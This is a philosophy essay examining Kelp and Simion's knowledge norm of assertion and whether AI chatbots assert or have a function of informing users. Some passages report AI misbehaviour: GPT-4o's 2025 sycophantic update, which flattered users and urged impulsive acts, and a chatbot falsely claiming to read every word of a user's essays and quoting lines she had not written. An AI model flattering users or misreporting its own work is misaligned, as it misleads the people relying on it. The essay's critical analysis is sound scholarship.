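# Christoph Kelp's functionalist account of assertion and the outputs of AI chatbots

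## Kelp and Simion's account of assertion

According to the functionalist account of assertion that Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion defend in *Sharing Knowledge* (2021), the practice of stating things exists to give hearers knowledge, and this explains why speakers should state only what they know. The core of the theory comes from Kelp's earlier article *Assertion* (2018). Kelp and Simion had human speakers in mind, and Kelp does not appear to have applied the account to chatbots in print. But chatbots now make a great many statements, some of them important. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol a healthy adult may take in a day, and it correctly replies that the limit is four grams. Is being correct enough to make the statement proper, or must the chatbot, or somebody behind it, know that the figure is correct? Perhaps all that matters is whether the person who asked comes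 to know the limit.

Assertion is the speech act of stating that something is so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes it as the default act in English for a sentence in the indicative mood, such as "John is in his office". Testimony is telling considered as a source of knowledge or belief for the person told. Most of what anyone knows about medicine or history comes from testimony.

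To build a chatbot, a developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and trains it on a vast body of text to predict the next word or word-fragment from those before it. After this stage, called pre-training, the system can continue almost any text, accurate or not, in the same style. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the network further, using examples of good answers and scores that people or other programs give to its attempts, until it answers questions usefully. Users then interact with the deployed system, which often has standing instructions from the company and tools such as web search. Nobody has to check the sentence about paracetamol before a user reads it.

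### The knowledge rule

Timothy Williamson gave the rule its standard form in 1996: "One must: assert p only if one knows p", where p stands for any statement. Since nobody can know a falsehood, the knowledge rule forbids honest mistakes as well as lies. It also forbids guesses that happen to be right.

The main evidence for the rule comes from ordinary conversation. If Ann says that the train leaves at six, Ben may ask "How do you know?", although Ann has said nothing about herself, and she cannot dismiss the question by replying that she never claimed to know. If he says "You don't know that!", he goes further and rejects her authority to make the claim. A person who cannot answer a question about trains says "I don't know", which would be an odd reply if knowledge had nothing to do with answering. G. E. Moore noticed that "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, even though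 both halves could be true together. The rule explains the absurdity. To obey it, a speaker would have to know that the whole sentence is true, and so would have to know that dogs bark, but then the second half would be false.

Lottery cases bear on how much evidence a speaker needs to assert something. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, the chance that a given ticket will lose is 999,999 in a million. Many people still find it wrong to tell its owner before the draw, "Your ticket will lose", though adding "almost certainly" would make it fine. Defenders of the rule say that the odds alone do not give the speaker knowledge. If they are right, a high probability short of certainty is never enough by itself to justify a flat assertion.

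Peter Graham (2023) disputes this evidence in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*. He observes that people who ask "How do you know?" are usually satisfied by good reasons and don't then ask again how the speaker knows. He also gives little weight to lottery judgements because they vary from person to person, as Matthew Benton, a defender of the rule, concedes. Moore's sentence may have a purely linguistic explanation too. Graham cites Peter van Elswyk's proposal that a plain English statement contains a silent "I know", so that Moore's speaker takes back with one half of the sentence what the other half conveys.

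### Functions and hearts

Kelp and Simion want to say why assertion should have such a rule at all, and for that they turn to function. An etiological function is an effect that past items of a kind had, that was beneficial, and that helps explain why the kind still exists. Jonathan Ichikawa (2024), in *Prescriptive and Evaluative Norms of Assertion*, a critical notice of the book, quotes their definition, and each of its conditions is easy to see in the heart:

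- Past items of the type produced the effect in the ancestors of the present system. Past hearts pumped blood.
- Producing the effect benefited those ancestors. Circulating blood kept them alive.
- That benefit contributes to the explanation of why the type exists in the system now. Animals whose hearts pumped well lived to have offspring with hearts.

Hearts have always thumped too, but the noise kept nobody alive, so thumping is not a function of the heart. Because the definition depends on past effects, a diseased heart that can no longer pump still has pumping as its function, which is why it is a bad heart. Nobody has to intend the effect, whereas an artefact has a design function only if its makers intended the effect. The history also need not be biological. In *The Function of Assertion and Social Norms*, Graham (2019) counts learning, imitation and manufacture as ways in which past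 benefits can keep a thing in existence. For example, people keep making screwdrivers because earlier ones drove in screws.

Kelp and Simion compare assertion to a coffee shop to show how it fits the definition. John Greco (2023) explains in a review of *Sharing Knowledge* that baristas produce espresso, customers get pleasure from it, and the customers' money keeps the baristas at work. In assertion, speakers are the producers and hearers are the consumers, who give belief instead of money.

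Kelp and Simion argue that assertions have, in the past, given hearers knowledge of what speakers told them. This benefited both sides, since hearers could act on what they learned and speakers gained influence over what others believed. The benefit also helps explain why the practice persists, because hearers who got nothing from believing would stop believing, and speakers whom no one believed would have little reason to go on. Kelp and Simion conclude that assertion has the etiological function of generating knowledge in hearers.

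Kelp and Simion derive two distinct norms from this account. The first is a standard of evaluation, on which a good assertion is disposed to give hearers knowledge of what it states when it works normally in normal conditions. Because the standard concerns a disposition, an assertion can be good even if the hearer was not listening, just as an espresso can be good even if the customer spills it. A speaker can also meet the standard without knowing what she asserts, as a teacher may do when she asserts sound science that she does not believe.

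The other norm is the knowledge rule, which concerns what a speaker may do. Kelp and Simion derive it from assertion's function. They argue that it makes sense to regulate a product by rules when it matters that the product works reliably, some ways of producing it are more reliable than others, and the producers are human beings averse to criticism. Assertion meets all these conditions. The knowledge rule is suitable because, in the vast majority of cases, hearers gain knowledge from testimony only if the speaker already has it. On this view the rule is a means to an end, and its justification depends on who is speaking. It would need a new argument for producers who were indifferent to criticism or could inform people without knowing anything themselves.

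### Whether the rule makes assertion what it is

Williamson took the knowledge rule to be the single constitutive rule of assertion, the rule that makes assertion the activity it is, just as the rules of chess make chess the game it is. In *The C account of assertion* (2018), Kelp and Simion accept the rule but deny that it has this status.

Kelp and Simion start with games. Someone who sometimes cheats at draughts is still playing draughts, but someone who persistently moves the pieces forwards and sideways, never diagonally, is not, even if he was taught the wrong rules and is doing his best. Kelp and Simion generalise that if a single rule constitutes an activity, nobody can break that rule nearly all the time and still engage in the activity. They then consider a compulsive liar who is very well informed and asserts only what he believes to be false. He breaks the knowledge rule almost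 every time he speaks, and the rival rules of truth, belief and justification almost as often. Yet he still makes assertions. His hearers hold him responsible for their truth, and when they find him out they conclude that he lied to them, which he could hardly have done without stating anything. So none of these rules can be the sole constitutive rule of assertion. Kelp and Simion add the case of a sincere speaker whom a demon deceives about nearly everything, and who still makes assertions even though nearly all of them are false.

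The conclusion follows from the premises, and the liar is a convincing case, but the generalisation from draughts is easier to doubt. A man who breaks every promise he makes has still made promises, yet the duty to keep one's word seems to be part of what makes promising the act it is. A defender of Williamson could likewise say that the rule of assertion has to bind the speaker, whether or not he ever obeys it. Kelp and Simion consider the nearby suggestion that a constitutive rule is one that necessarily governs every performance of an act. They answer that moral rules do this as well, but do not constitute draughts. This shows that the suggestion is incomplete, but it doesn't answer the objection from the promise-breaker.

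Their result is limited. The knowledge rule could still be one constitutive rule among several, and Greco reports that the book itself defends a weaker constitutive claim. But if the result holds, it rules out a quick argument that a chatbot makes no assertions because it so often states what it does not know.

### True belief, and other functions

Graham accepts most of the functional argument but concludes only that the function of assertion is to induce true belief. He builds on C. A. J. Coady's thought experiment about Martians whose reports on absent things always prove false. No Martian would have reason to rely on such reports, and Graham adds that speakers would then stop making them. Truth therefore keeps the practice going, though Graham notes that the argument shows only that some reports must be true, not that most are. Communication can survive a good deal of falsehood. John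 Turri notes in *Experimental Work on the Norms of Assertion* (2017) that in some species over two-thirds of predator alarm calls are false.

It is not obvious that knowledge explains anything here that truth does not. A traveller who finds the well because an informant guessed correctly benefits as much as one whose informant knew the way. Kelp and Simion could reply that hearers go on trusting particular people rather than judging each report separately, and that an informant who is right by luck will not be right for long. The reply has some force, but it appeals to reliability, which many philosophers distinguish from knowledge.

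Ichikawa thinks that producing knowledge and producing true belief can both be functions of assertion. Whenever an assertion gave someone knowledge, it also gave them a true belief, and the definition allows one practice to have many functions. Building social ties and creating common ground plausibly meet its conditions as well. Kelp and Simion say in a footnote that they simply assume knowledge is the only epistemic function of assertion. Without that assumption, their definition of goodness leads to contradiction. If sweaters have the functions of keeping people warm and making them look good, a warm, ugly sweater is both good and not good. One could repair the definition by calling things good with respect to a given function, but then disposing hearers to know would be only one of the ways an assertion could be good.

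Ichikawa also examines the step from function to rule, and treats reliability as a ratio:

number of assertions that give hearers knowledge of what they state ÷ number of all assertions

Suppose that speakers make 100 assertions and know 60 of them to be true, and that only 50 of those 60 give hearers knowledge. If none of the other 40 do, the ratio of knowledge-giving assertions to all assertions is 50/100. If everyone obeyed the knowledge rule, it would rise to 50/60, and Ichikawa agrees that enforcing the rule would probably have some such effect. He rejects Kelp and Simion's further argument that a bystander who calls out "You don't know that!" improves reliability by keeping others from believing the speaker. The speaker has already made the assertion, so it counts in the denominator whether or not anyone believes it. The bystander improves only the proportion of beliefs from testimony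 that amount to knowledge. One could reply that a speaker who dislikes criticism may keep quiet next time, which would raise the ratio.

A harder problem is that other rules would also raise the share of assertions that give hearers knowledge. "Assert only what your audience does not already know" would remove statements that have no chance of giving anyone new knowledge. "Assert only what your audience will thereby come to know" would remove every assertion that fails to produce knowledge. Others have argued for hearer-centred rules on different grounds. *From objections to KNA to a case for a hearer-centered norm* (Ferreira Filho, 2025), for example, starts from objections to the knowledge rule. Kelp and Simion's functional argument makes the knowledge rule sensible, but gives no reason to prefer it to these competitors.

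Greco, who is far more sympathetic, questions the word "generate". Kelp and Simion themselves accept that testimony usually transmits knowledge the speaker already has and rarely creates knowledge the speaker lacked, so he concludes that they should say the function is transmission. The difference may be largely verbal for human speakers, because the hearer ends up knowing either way, but it is substantive for chatbots. If a machine has no knowledge of its own, it has none to transmit, though it might still bring a user to know something. Greco also suspects that how good an assertion is depends partly on whether it does what the speaker intended. If so, the etiological account covers only part of the subject and doesn't compete with theories that begin from speakers' intentions.

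### What ordinary speakers think

Turri has done the most to test the knowledge rule by experiment. In his best-known story, Maria owns so many watches that she relies on an inventory to keep track of them. A guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. Some participants read that the inventory is right, and others that it is wrong, as it rarely is. In a preregistered replication with 210 participants, reported in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, Turri (2021) found that 92.7% thought Maria should tell her guest she has the watch when she did have it, and 18.8% when she did not, though her evidence was the same. A rule of truth would also predict this result, but another of his studies held truth fixed. In that study, the water at a beach is safe, and Alicia either thinks it is, is certain it is, or knows it is. Participants tended to agree that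 she should tell the other people there that it is safe only when she knew it was.

Markus Kneer (2021), in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, got the opposite result in a study with 1,091 participants. In one scenario, Bob has good reason to believe that his colleague Jill drives an American car, but she has changed to a German one. 80% of the Americans, 75% of the Germans and 83% of the Japanese said that Bob should say she drives an American car. They did insist on evidence. In another scenario, Carlos tells a woman the gate for her flight. At least 96% in each country approved when he had found the flight in the departure list, but only between 2% and 12% did when he had just a hunch.

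Neri Marsili and Alexander Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, attribute Turri's results to an ambiguity in the word "should", which can refer to what a rule permits or to what would serve the speaker's aims, and Maria presumably aims to tell the truth. Graham reports that when Marsili and Wiegmann reran the watch story, 180 of 202 participants said that Maria should not claim to own the Rolex. Of those who could choose any of several reasons, 91% chose that she would fail in her intention to tell the truth, and 10% that she would violate the norms of conversation. They then changed the story so that Maria had already answered, and asked what she should have said. This time 155 of 200 participants sided with her. The ambiguity is probably real, but it cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Kneer's question about Bob also used "should".

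Kelp and Simion reply, as many defenders of the rule do, that Maria broke it but had a good excuse, and that people confuse an excusable breach with no breach. People do make this mistake. When told about a driver who speeds because a mechanic's error has left her speedometer wrong, about half of participants deny that she did anything incorrect, yet well over 90% agree that she broke a rule once they can add that she did so inadvertently. Marsili and Wiegmann offered the same option to the 155 participants who had sided with Maria, and 139 of them still said that she had broken no rule. With a gentler wording, about a quarter of those who thought her answer permissible chose the excuse. That is too few to support the claim that most people enforce the rule.

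In *The truth about assertion and retraction*, Kneer and Marsili review such studies and conclude that truth is a standard for the success of an assertion, while permission to assert requires only justification. Graham reaches a similar view, on which knowledge is the mark of the best assertions. Both positions are much closer to Kelp and Simion's account of good assertion than to their rule for speakers. Kelp and Simion could give up the rule and keep their account of assertion's function, since people who assert only what they have good reason to believe will also pass on a great deal of knowledge. They would then need another explanation of why "You don't know that!" is a fair complaint against someone who had good reasons.

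## Does a chatbot have the function of giving people knowledge?

Kelp and Simion's argument for the knowledge rule relies on speakers disliking criticism, so it does not obviously apply to a machine. But a knowledge norm could still apply to a chatbot through a function of its own. There are facts about how a washing machine ought to work, even though it cannot dislike criticism. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) base an account of AI on such facts.

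### Functions and obligations

Simion and Kelp ask what makes an AI system trustworthy. Many philosophers think that a trustworthy person needs goodwill or a virtuous character, and a self-driving car seems to have neither. Simion and Kelp propose instead that being trustworthy means having a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and that an AI system gets its obligations from its functions. The system is maximally trustworthy with regard to a task if its disposition to meet its function-based obligations to do that task is maximally strong, and it is more trustworthy the closer it comes to this. It doesn't need a psychology, because having such an obligation only means that there is a way it ought to work, just as a heart ought to beat at a certain rate.

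Kelp and Simion's *Trustworthy AI* (2024), a reply to critics of the account, uses an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley to separate trust from reliance. John brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues may predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but they have no right to expect it of him, because he has no obligation to bring them. Similarly, someone who has had a year of correct answers from a chatbot may predict another. If the chatbot also has the function of informing her, she has a right to expect a correct answer, and one that misinforms her is a malfunction.

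An artefact can get a design function from its makers' intentions and an etiological function from the past benefits of its type. It can have a design function without ever fulfilling it, and Simion and Kelp remark that the Museum of Failed Inventions is full of such artefacts. A knife has the function of cutting in both senses. It works properly by the design standard if it works as its maker intended, and by the etiological standard if it works in a way that reliably cuts in normal conditions. Where the standards conflict, Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological one overrides the other, because reliably doing its job comes first for a functional thing.

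They apply this rule to an AI system that diagnoses cancer. A design flaw leaves the system unable to recognise the simplest and most common tumours. In a worse version, the design includes a line that makes the system crash whenever it is given a scan of such a tumour. Both systems work as designed, so they meet the design standard. But cancer detectors continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, so both systems fail the etiological standard, which overrides the design standard. Both are therefore less trustworthy than an ordinary detector.

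The verdict is plausible, but the first version does not need the override rule. Its designer presumably meant it to find tumours and built it badly, so it already fails at its design function. Design and history conflict only in the case of the deliberate crash, and there the verdict depends on which type the machine belongs to. A hospital might build an identical machine to teach doctors to notice when a detector has failed, and that machine would be working well. It is often unclear which type an AI system belongs to. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) tries to establish real kinds of AI system from their functions, operational principles and normal configurations, but does not succeed. ChatGPT is a language model, a chatbot and a commercial product, and each of these types may persist for a different reason.

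In their article on AI, Simion and Kelp use people telling things to each other as an example of a practice with a function, and describe it as "malfunctioning when done non-knowledgeably". The reasoning is the same as in *Sharing Knowledge*, where telling has the function of giving hearers knowledge. Simion and Kelp do not extend the example to machines. The function belongs to a human practice, and a machine does not acquire it merely by producing similar sentences. The machine must either take part in the practice or have such a function of its own.

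### What keeps chatbots in existence

A chatbot's etiological function is whatever earlier chatbots did that benefited somebody and that helps explain why companies still make them. Simion and Kelp do not ask what this is, so any answer is a reconstruction of what their account implies. The plausible candidates are predicting text, informing users and pleasing them.

Prediction is the best candidate for a chatbot's function if we look only at how developers make the underlying network. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) hold that a configuration of weights, the network's adjustable numbers, gets its function from its role in reducing prediction errors during training, much as biological structures get theirs from evolution. That role explains why the network has the weights it does, but not why companies keep making chatbots, since few customers want next-word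 predictions for their own sake. Prediction therefore looks more like the means by which a chatbot does whatever people value it for than like its function.

Informing users is a stronger candidate. People ask chatbots about medicines, tax and history. Some learn what they wanted to know, and their business helps pay for the next model, much as espresso drinkers keep the barista employed. Training also selects for accuracy to some extent. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that developers fine-tune chatbots for factual accuracy, among other things. They argue that internal states which help produce true answers are retained through this process because they carry information that matters to success.

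In a symposium on Simion and Kelp's article, J. Adam Carter holds instead that ChatGPT's makers optimised it for fluent conversation, and that fluency takes priority over accuracy where the two conflict. His 2023 description fits pre-training better than fine-tuning in which developers reward correct answers directly. Even so, selecting for true answers supports the view that a chatbot's function is to give true beliefs at least as well as the view that its function is to give knowledge, so Graham's objection to the original account applies here too.

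A chatbot can please users without informing them, as happened in April 2025 after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the reward signals used in fine-tuning score responses on such things as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

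Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But it did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which specifically tracked flattery, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

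The update malfunctioned by the design standard, since OpenAI had not intended the flattery. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI describes its goal for ChatGPT as helping users "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities". Only making decisions clearly calls for knowledge.

The etiological standard is harder to apply. A version that pleased people at first disappeared within a week and a less flattering one survived, which counts against immediate approval as the effect that keeps chatbots in existence. Yet OpenAI also cited users' approval as its reason for releasing the update, and part of its remedy was to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". If a chatbot persists because it satisfies people over months, satisfaction is still the effect that keeps it in existence. OpenAI called the responses "disingenuous", but it wrote mostly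 about distress, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour rather than false information.

Better evidence would come from cases in which the truth displeases people even in the long run. If companies kept accurate chatbots in such cases and dropped pleasant, inaccurate ones, chatbots would persist partly because they inform users, whether or not the information pleases them. For now, chatbots plausibly have both functions. Simion and Kelp's rule ranks etiological functions above design functions, but it does not determine which of two conflicting etiological functions prevails.

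### Machines that do the wrong job well

If holding people's attention is what keeps a chatbot in existence, it resembles the machine in Carter's main objection, YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching. As Kelp and Simion report it, the objection is a dilemma. If only representational functions create obligations, that is, functions of getting the world right, such as recognising tumours, then the recommender is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, and neither is AlphaCode, a system that writes useful programs. If other functions create obligations too, a recommender that keeps people watching while it spreads conspiracy theories may count as maximally trustworthy. Rune Nyrup, another contributor to the symposium, also worries that the account is too permissive.

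Kelp and Simion let all functions count and deny that the result is absurd. They hold that the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, because it has no function, and so no obligation, to prevent them. They compare it to a gang member who swiftly carries out a killing on his boss's orders. The killing is abhorrent, but he is still trustworthy as a gang member. Moral norms affect whether people should use the recommender and how they should use or modify it, but not how trustworthy it is.

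So a chatbot whose only function is to hold attention would have no obligation to give its users knowledge. It could be working properly even if it told a user a gripping falsehood about paracetamol. She could still blame the company on moral grounds, but not call the machine defective. The comparison with the gang member also leaves out whom the machine is trustworthy to. The gang member is trustworthy to his boss but hardly to his victim. Kelp and Simion specify what a machine is trustworthy to do, but a user also needs to know whether it is trustworthy to her.

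The override rule makes this problem worse. Most chatbots might persist because they please people, while one company designs its chatbot to tell users the truth even when it is unwelcome. The design standard would then require truth, the etiological standard would require pleasing answers, and the override rule would give precedence to the etiological standard. The honest chatbot would therefore malfunction whenever its true answers put users off. Kelp and Simion could avoid this result by counting honest chatbots as a new type, but then the sabotaged tumour detector might be a new type as well.

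Nyrup proposes that a machine's obligations come from the social practices in which it plays a human-like role. On his view, the machine is subject to the norms that should govern the practice, which are partly those that would best allow it to achieve its social function. Kelp and Simion reply that the social function of YouTube's recommender may be just to recommend watchable content. They add that if playing a human-like role made machines subject to moral norms, the robots that have replaced factory workers would be subject to them too.

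Neither reply has much force when applied to a chatbot that answers questions. The practice would be telling, and Kelp and Simion themselves hold that telling has the function of giving hearers knowledge. The resulting norm would concern how well telling works, so it would not be a moral norm. A weld can likewise be good or bad even though the robot that made it has no moral duties. Combined with *Sharing Knowledge*, Nyrup's proposal would give a chatbot an obligation to inform people even if its makers only want to hold their attention, provided that its answers belong to the practice of telling.

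Dong-yong Choi (2023), in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, doubts that functions create obligations. He imagines that a bioengineer creates a human being with a mind set on navigating vehicles, and that she survives because she is good at it. She has no obligation to navigate, so it is unclear why a GPS with a similar design and history should have one. Kelp and Simion reply that a functional item need only fulfil its function when it functions normally in normal conditions. A GPS that nobody installs, or that sits in a car nobody drives, violates no obligation. The same qualification might excuse a chatbot's falsehood when a user has asked it to play a liar.

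The reply clarifies the obligation but does not address the navigator, who could be fully able to give directions in an ordinary car and still be free to refuse. A better answer is that a GPS has an obligation in a weaker sense than a person does, meaning only that it is defective if it sends drivers the wrong way. If so, a chatbot is obliged to give its users knowledge only in this weaker sense, and any fuller duty must fall on the people behind it. According to Kelp and Simion, the fourth commentator, Fei Song, takes a similar view. She thinks that current AI systems can at most be reliable, and that people should trust the wider network if its human members have goodwill and its machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion object that such a network can still inflict systemic injustice.

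### Functions from present use

A chatbot might also get its function from what people now do with it. Iwan Williams presented this proposal at ESPP 2026, a philosophy and psychology conference. Williams's *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* defines an AI system's deployment function as what people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if the company trained it to predict text.

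Williams developed the idea to explain what the internal states of AI models represent, but it also bears on what chatbots ought to do for their users. If deployment functions set the standard, the honest chatbot in an industry of flattering ones works properly, because its function doesn't depend on the history of other chatbots. A new kind of system can also have a function before it has had any successes.

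Williams has to answer Hurshman's 2024 argument about whether opaque algorithms have functions. As Williams reports it, engineers' intentions cannot give functions to the components of an opaque neural network, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. Williams responds with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but Williams holds that the minerals had the function of forming them, since this contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete. Likewise, on Williams's view, a component of a network has the function of doing whatever it does to help the system serve its purpose.

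The example is persuasive, but a norm of informing users does not depend on it. Hurshman's argument, as Williams reports it, is about components, and engineers who cannot explain what one part of a chatbot does can still intend the whole chatbot to answer questions.

A more serious difficulty is that things acquire deployment functions too easily. Design, deployment and use are each sufficient, so a chatbot can have the function of holding attention because its maker deploys it for that, and the function of informing people because they consult it. The definition doesn't specify which function takes precedence. Use alone also seems insufficient to give something a function. If someone ruins a wet phone by drying it with a hairdryer, the hairdryer hasn't malfunctioned. A natural restriction would be to count only uses that the maker invites or knowingly accepts. Asking ChatGPT factual questions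 would still count, since OpenAI takes correctness into account when it rewards answers in training.

Even if a chatbot has the function of answering questions, it takes a further argument to show that it has the function of giving people knowledge, because a lucky guess can also answer a question. But people who ask how much paracetamol they may take want an answer they can safely act on, and a source that is right only by luck does not give them one. So a chatbot offered as a source of health information plausibly has the function of giving people knowledge, whatever explains why its predecessors stayed on the market. If a company instead sells the chatbot as a companion, whether it has this function when a user asks about paracetamol depends largely on whether the company knew that people asked it such questions.

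## Do chatbots make assertions?

A chatbot sold purely as a companion may not have the function of informing anyone. Its statements could still fall under Kelp and Simion's norms if they belonged to the human practice of assertion, which Nyrup's appeal to social practices also requires. Kelp and Simion's theory does not settle whether they belong, because it explains what makes an assertion good rather than what counts as one.

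### Whether the sentences mean anything

To state that the daily limit for paracetamol is four grams, a chatbot must at least produce a sentence with that meaning. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, set out three claims that cannot all be true:

- Chatbot talk is meaningful.
- Talk is meaningful only if whoever produces it has communicative intentions, such as the intention to make a hearer believe something.
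- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) denies that chatbot talk is meaningful. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that chatbots have intentions, and regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent that has beliefs and makes assertions. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires intentions. They imagine a doctor who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse then tests a patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions, although he never intended to give her any. Similarly, someone who says "tennis bat" when she intended to say "tennis racket" has still produced the word "bat". Stone and Stojnić hold that words get their meaning from conventions and from the history of their use, and that a machine can draw on both.

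The doctor did intend to tell somebody something, so his case shows that what a sentence means can differ from what the speaker intended, but not that a sentence can have meaning without any intention behind it. Yet it is hard to criticise chatbots without granting that their sentences mean something. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to assess her essays. It told her it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had not written. As Stone and Stojnić point out, we can call these claims false only if they mean something.

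An utterance can be meaningful without being an assertion, though. Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone produces a true sentence but asserts nothing. Stone and Stojnić do not assume that chatbots perform speech acts.

### Reasons for thinking that chatbots assert

Williams and Bayne (2024), who give the microphone example in *Chatting with Bots*, nevertheless offer three reasons for taking chatbot assertion seriously. First, chatbots arguably have the function of informing people, which fits accounts of assertion such as Graham's and Kelp and Simion's. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with sentences, such as ask questions, issue warnings and tell stories. People complain that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it gets a court case wrong, but not when it invents a character for a story they asked for. This complaint presupposes that the chatbot presents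 only some of its sentences as fact. Third, chatbots behave much as people do after asserting something. They defend what they said, explain it, mostly avoid contradicting it, and retract it if a user shows that it lacks support.

Having the function of informing people cannot be sufficient for making assertions, since a thermometer has that function too. How chatbots respond to challenges is also weaker evidence of assertion than it looks. According to research that Stone and Stojnić cite, chatbots frequently abandon correct answers when users challenge them, and a speaker who gives way to good and bad challenges alike is not responding to reasons. The contrast between fact and fiction is better evidence, because it holds even for a chatbot that is often wrong.

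Ordinary people are willing to say that a machine lied, at least in a story. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, told 333 participants in the United States about Ken, a hotel receptionist who thinks the manager is in her office but tells a guest that she is out. Some participants read that Ken was a human and others that he was an advanced robot. When the manager was in her office, 92% of each group said that Ken had lied. When she had slipped out, so that Ken's statement was accidentally true, 75% said that the human had lied and 64% that the robot had, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human.

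Anyone who says that the robot lied presumably thinks that it stated something. But the story specifies that Ken knows the manager's habits, thinks that she is in, and, as a robot, can make its own decisions. The answers therefore show how people classify a machine that has thoughts, but not whether they think a chatbot has any.

### Understanding, belief and other minds

One of the four objections that Williams and Bayne also collect is the objection from understanding, which holds that chatbots assert nothing because a speaker can assert only what she understands, and chatbots do not understand their sentences. Critics add that a system trained only on text has no access to what words like "red" or "sad" stand for. Williams and Bayne reply that understanding comes in degrees, and that a blind person can partly grasp the concept of red through its connections with other concepts. They also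 note that many chatbots now process images and sound as well as text.

Kelp and Simion could instead question whether assertion requires understanding, since a hearer can learn something from a sentence even if whoever produces it does not understand it. For example, a messenger can bring someone important news by memorising a sentence in a foreign language. But the messenger is most naturally described as delivering somebody else's assertion, which suggests that informing a hearer is not sufficient for asserting.

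According to the objection from attitudes, a speaker must be capable of belief and intention, and chatbots are capable of neither. Liars can assert what they don't believe, but Bernard Williams thought that assertion involves deciding whether to say what one believes, which a machine without beliefs cannot do. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne answer that chatbots may have states that are partly like beliefs. They cite an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity in two of Meta's Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted this activity, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. The evidence for intentions is more limited. Another team found internal states that act as compact instructions for tasks such as translation, and could start or interrupt a task by altering them.

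On most views knowledge requires belief, so a chatbot without beliefs would break the knowledge rule with every statement. Kelp and Simion can accept this without denying that the chatbot makes assertions, because they deny that the rule alone constitutes assertion. Their example of the compulsive liar shows that an asserter can break the rule nearly every time. But the liar has beliefs and speaks against them, so the example doesn't show that something incapable of obeying the rule can assert.

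The objection from other minds draws on Paul Grice's influential account, in which a speaker intends the hearer to form a belief, to recognise this intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition. On this objection, chatbots cannot form such intentions because they cannot reason reliably about what other people think. Stone and Stojnić add that the scores used in fine-tuning reflect the combined preferences of paid raters, not the beliefs of the person reading the answer.

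The studies that Williams and Bayne cite found chatbots' reasoning about other minds brittle, but they tested models from 2024 or earlier. In any case, Grice's conditions may be too demanding even for people. Children under three probably don't meet them, and adults often talk without elaborate reasoning about their hearers' minds. Kelp and Simion's more direct reply is that assertion persists because hearers gain knowledge and speakers gain influence. Neither benefit requires the hearer to work out layers of intention.

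### Norms, sanctions and responsibility

The remaining objection is that chatbots can't make assertions because the norms of assertion don't apply to them. On this view, a speaker must be subject to those norms to assert anything, just as a player must be subject to the rules of chess to play chess. Kelp and Simion agree that norms govern assertion. The dispute is over what it takes for a norm to apply to a particular speaker.

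Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, answer that the speaker must be open to sanction. They also require that an asserter's outputs have descriptive functions, which roughly means that the outputs are supposed to be true or informative. A model fresh from pre-training fails this test because its outputs need only be statistically probable. A model that developers have fine-tuned for correctness may pass it, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that even this model is not open to sanction. As Williams and Bayne report the argument, sanction has three conditions:

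- Hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can learn how far to rely on a chatbot. Fine-tuning may also make a chatbot sensitive to its credibility, because people's judgements of its answers shape its later answers. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot. It would need to have interests, which would probably require it to be conscious or care about something.

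Their example is a thermometer with a feedback button. Users press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users keep track of its accuracy, and it responds to their feedback. Yet it seems implausible that the thermometer asserts anything, or that pressing the button is a sanction.

The thermometer is a poor test of whether interests matter to assertion, because it also cannot understand or defend a reading, and either inability might explain why it doesn't assert. A better test would be a machine that lacks only interests, but whether such a machine can assert is the question in dispute. Williams and Bayne add that losing credibility is not clearly bad for toddlers either.

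Kelp and Simion's argument for the knowledge rule comes close to Butlin and Viebahn's third condition, since it relies on speakers minding criticism. But the standard for good assertion does not involve sanctions, so a chatbot without interests could make good and bad assertions even if the rule did not bind it. Sanctions can also affect a chatbot's developer. When users objected to GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, OpenAI's reputation was at stake, whether or not the model had anything to lose.

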